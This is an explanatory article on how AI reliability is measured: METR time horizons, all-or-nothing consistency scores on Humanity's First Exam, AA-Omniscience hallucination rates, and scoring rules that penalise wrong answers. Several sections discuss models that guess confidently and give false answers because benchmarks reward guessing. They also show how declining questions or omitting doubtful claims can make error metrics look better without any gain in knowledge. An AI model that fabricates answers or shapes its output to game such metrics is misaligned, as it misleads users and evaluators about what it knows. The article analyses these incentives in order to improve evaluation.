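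Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An agent that books flights or repairs software has many possible actions, some much harder than others, and more than one correct plan. It may also be able to undo a mistake, but their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for doing so.

### Horizons measured in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a better-known measure of task length, the 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

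Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If every hour of human work contained the same number of equally difficult steps, the formula would imply that a 3.6-month doubling time meant the error rate per step was falling by about 90% a year.

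But the number of steps in an hour of human work varies. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). One programmer may spend an hour on a hundred routine edits and another on a single obscure bug. A model might do all the edits with one short script and never find the bug. Long tasks may also require knowledge or judgement that short ones don't, so a model can fail them without making more errors per step. An agent that runs its own program can also notice and fix an error, a possibility the formula excludes.

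A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can mean that the model has an even chance on each task, or that it always finishes half of them and never finishes the rest. The formula describes only the first case.

Some work can't be measured this way at all. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Counting steps would not explain that failure, because a design can be useless even if the model carried out every step correctly.

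The doubling time is therefore strong evidence that models can finish longer tasks, but not that their error rate per step is falling at any particular speed.

### Easy questions asked again and again

Long tasks require many different successes in a row. A tester can also require a run of successes on short questions, by asking each one several times and giving credit only if every answer is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, scored 18 models this way.

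The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variations with the same logic. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families with images and 57 with text only.

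The questions are easy for people, but Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Error rates should therefore be higher than on everyday questions of similar difficulty. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the best models.

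Kelly and colleagues report several scores, whose names differ by a single symbol:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are right;
- pass@4 counts a prompt as solved if at least one of four attempts is right;
- pass⁴ counts a prompt as solved only if all four attempts are right;
- family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once;
- family pass⁴ is the share of families in which all four attempts at all four prompts are right.

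The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same model. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being right, pass@4 is 94% and pass⁴ is 6%.

Faisal states that family pass⁴ requires 16 correct answers, and Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also refers to 16 right answers in a row. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The usual way to estimate pass⁴ from six answers is to list the 15 possible sets of four and take the share that contain no error. A single wrong answer appears in 10 of the 15 sets, so the model loses two-thirds of the credit for that prompt.

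### Sixteen successes and the prediction from independence

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass⁴ scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap. It was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst.

Some gap would appear even if errors were completely random. If *a* is the chance that a single attempt is right and errors are independent, then

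family pass⁴ = a¹⁶

If errors were independent, a model with *a* between 96% and 98% would get all 16 answers right in 52% to 72% of families. The measured average is much higher, at 85.8%. Faisal ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 97.8% on single attempts. It got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families, compared with the 70% expected if its errors were independent. So the best models are less consistent than their single-attempt scores seem to suggest, but more consistent than they would be if they made the same number of mistakes at random.

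More than four successes are required, although "family of four" and "pass⁴" both suggest four. With four, Astra's expected score would be 91.5% if errors were independent, close to the measured 92.4%. The errors would then seem independent, when they are heavily concentrated.

Astra gave an average of 0.35 wrong answers in each family's 16 attempts. Only 7.6% of families contained any, so a failed family had about 4.6 wrong answers. If the errors had been random, 30% of families would have contained at least one, with about 1.2 in each of those. If Astra had always failed the same 2.2% of prompts (12 of the 544), each in a different family, and always solved the rest, it would have passed 91.2% of families. It actually passed slightly more, so some families must have had wrong answers on more than one prompt.

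The all-or-nothing rule makes progress easier to see here, unlike in a saturated long answer, because the expected number of errors among 16 attempts is well below 1. If a model with Astra's accuracy halved its errors, its single-attempt score would rise from 97.8% to 98.9%, while its chance of succeeding on all 16 independent attempts would rise from 70% to 84%. The top five models' scores also span 12 points on family pass⁴ but only about two on pass@1.

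The wider spread makes scores less precise, because the exam has 136 families and each is worth about 0.7 points. For a score near 92%, the standard error from the choice of families alone is about 2.3 points. According to Rojas, Kelly and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling whole families, which allows for related errors within a family.

### Where the failures are

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so the average prompt with an image must have produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as the average text-only prompt.

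This helps explain why errors were so concentrated. A model that can't tell which way an arrow points in one picture may misread it every time, and may also misread the three similar pictures in that family. Repeating the question then adds fewer new chances to fail than asking 16 unrelated questions would.

Longer reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. The running-total test gave the model the correct numbers, and it could use its reasoning to combine them. If a model misreads an image, careful reasoning may start from the wrong facts.

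AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, also have trouble repeating a success. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that all the models it tested had a large gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score also covers qualities such as predictability and safety, so its slow rise does not contradict the formula, which concerns only how often a model gets everything right.

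## Hallucination rates that depend on declining to answer

When a question calls for a single fact, an answer makes at most one claim, so errors can't compound. Some hallucination rates for such questions still change unexpectedly because a model can also decline to answer. One widely quoted rate can rise when a model learns something new.

### A denominator without the right answers

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering without web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

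hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

Partial answers count the same as abstentions, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The formula excludes correct answers.

Suppose a model gets 47 of 100 questions right and 19 wrong, and declines the other 34. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it got wrong or declined, which is 19/53, or 36%. If it then learns to answer 13 of the declined questions correctly, it still makes 19 errors, but the denominator falls to 40 and the rate rises to 47.5%. The table compares this change with two others.

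| Change | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 19 | 34 | 36% | 28 |
| Learns 13 answers it had declined to give | 60 | 19 | 21 | 47.5% | 41 |
| Learns 13 answers it had got wrong | 60 | 6 | 34 | 15% | 54 |
| Declines 13 questions it had got wrong | 47 | 6 | 47 | 11% | 41 |

The last column is the test's main result, which Artificial Analysis calls the net score. It improves by 13 points whether the model starts correctly answering 13 questions it used to decline or starts declining 13 questions it used to get wrong. The hallucination rate rises in the first case and falls in the second.

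A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. The small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in one earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. It therefore made at most one error per 100 questions, but the rate doesn't measure how many it could answer.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46 in every 100 questions, or about 40. Press reports have misread the rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, which gives these figures, describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but the model's right and wrong answers would then add up to 142% of the questions.

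The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro had the same 88% rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered more questions correctly, and that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than lack of knowledge. The number of errors can still fall when the rate stays the same, since at a constant 88% each additional right answer per 100 questions means 0.88 fewer wrong ones. A higher rate also doesn't always mean more overconfidence. In the example, the model that learned 13 answers had a higher rate but was no more likely to guess.

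### Errors per question

Two other rates use the same counts. The response-level error rate, *R*, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. Questions the model declined count as responses without errors, because declining makes no false claim. The claim-level error rate, *p*, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered.

The three rates can rank models differently. Oliver Shrimpton's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) compared several models in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a hallucination rate of 36% and a reported accuracy that month of 47%. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the figures were 28% and 25%. Claude therefore made about 19 errors per 100 questions and GLM about 21, even though GLM had the lower hallucination rate.

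The next table adds OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two models from the current version of the test. Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5. The counts are per 100 questions, calculated from published percentages, and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong (*R*) | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that were wrong (*p*) |
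|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 47 | 19 | 34 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 25 | 21 | 54 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

According to the description of Shrimpton's post, GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than GLM-5.2, which is the ratio of their hallucination rates. GPT-5.5 made about 1.8 times as many errors per question as GLM-5.2, but a smaller share of the answers it gave were wrong.

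Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones, so scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1. Removing a question that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, so the rate can't show whether a test has become harder in this way.

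Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the new version, at 54, although Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is at most Fable's 46. Given the 4% rate, its accuracy is then about 48% or less, so Argon must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions.

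Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. When Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains to "lower hallucinations and stronger agentic capabilities". Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the current index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

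This weighting can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered all the questions it now declines or answers only in part, about ten in every 100, and its other answers stayed the same. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 78%, adding 1.0 points to the index. But all its remaining failures would be wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, subtracting about 1.6 points. Its index score would therefore fall by about 0.6 points.

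### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the company's set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much declining to answer can change a model's error rate with little effect on its accuracy.

| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula | 99% | 33% |

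The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate, but the newer one makes about two-thirds fewer errors. OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions a model gets wrong, which is 75% for o4-mini and 26% for the newer model.

Per 100 questions, the newer model declined 51 more than o4-mini, got 49 fewer wrong and got two fewer right. If the two models know roughly the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's guesses on those 51 questions were right. Guessing would still raise o4-mini's score if only right answers counted.

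Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2026 Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it and loses no points if it is wrong. On 1,000 such questions, guessing would add about three right answers to its score and produce about 997 false statements without lowering the score. Developers who want their models to rank well therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

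Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention scores zero, a model whose answer has a chance *c* of being right can expect

c − k(1 − c)

points from giving it. This is positive only if *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To set the threshold at *t*, the tester therefore chooses

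k = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 75% for answering requires a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. Accuracy-only scoring has no penalty, so guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for each error, which sets the threshold at 50%. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* compares penalties for wrong answers to those on older SAT exams.

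Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests have little effect if hundreds of others still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis had the same concern about incentives when it launched AA-Omniscience. The index penalizes wrong guesses more than abstentions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). But Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that attempts that may fail are useful in some other work, such as coding new features.

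### False answers that a model is sure of

A serious objection to the remedy is that it removes only the errors a model can recognize as doubtful. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of ten answers, but only six are right. If it answers only when its confidence is above 75%, it will still give all ten, including the four wrong ones. The penalty for wrong answers would lower its score and give its developer a reason to correct the overconfidence. But the developer can do so only if the test questions reveal the problem, and the correction may not work on other questions.

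The SimpleQA results give this objection some support. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each error, it would have scored −4 per 100 questions, less than the zero it would have scored by declining them all. However, the SimpleQA prompt doesn't include a penalty for errors, and the model might have declined more questions if the prompt had included one.

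Kalai and colleagues reply that judging confidence in an answer can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can avoid errors by declining questions in Māori, but a model with partial knowledge of the language has the harder problem of estimating how likely its answer is to be correct.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from scoring. AA-Omniscience had penalized wrong answers for about seven months when Shrimpton listed GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%. Kalai and colleagues could answer that one test can't outweigh all the others. If so, their explanation will remain hard to test until most major benchmarks change.

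### Leaving doubtful claims out of a long answer

In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving out a claim, and the reader may not notice. Leaving out the claims most likely to be false reduces both *p* and the number of claims, *n*, so *R* can fall a lot even if the model knows no more than before.

Suppose a model could make 50 independent claims about a subject. It is 99.5% confident in 30 of them, 95% in ten, 80% in six and 50% in four, and its confidence matches how often it is right. The table shows what happens if it states only the claims above a given confidence threshold.

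| Threshold | Claims (*n*) | True claims | False claims (*np*) | *p* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46.2 | 3.85 | 7.7% | 99.2% |
| 75% | 46 | 44.2 | 1.85 | 4.0% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 39.4 | 0.65 | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| 99% | 30 | 29.9 | 0.15 | 0.5% | 14.0% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Because *R* starts near its maximum, leaving out the four most doubtful claims removes more than half of the false ones but lowers *R* by only 13 percentage points. Leaving out the next six removes fewer false claims but lowers *R* by 38 points. The last step removes an average of 9.5 true claims and 0.5 false ones.

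These reductions depend on the model assigning lower confidence to claims that are more likely to be false. If it left out ten claims at random instead of the ten with the lowest confidence, *R* would be about 97%, not 48.5%.

A threshold that works for single questions may also be too low for long answers. In the earlier example of 50 independent claims, *R* is still 39.5% when *p* is 1%. Bringing *R* below 10% would require about 99.8% confidence in each claim, and the scoring formula would then need a penalty of about 500 points per error.

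The number of true claims per answer helps distinguish a model that knows more from one that leaves more out. In OpenAI's August 2025 figures, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer false claims per answer than o3, but also 0.5 fewer correct ones. Omission alone could produce both drops. If true claims had risen while false ones fell, omission could not have fully explained the change.

A tester can also penalize omissions by specifying what an answer must contain. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which has 120 tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. A judge gives a document credit only if it meets every criterion for the task, and a material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. A model can't pass by omitting a required point it is unsure of, although it can still omit doubtful details that the criteria don't mention.
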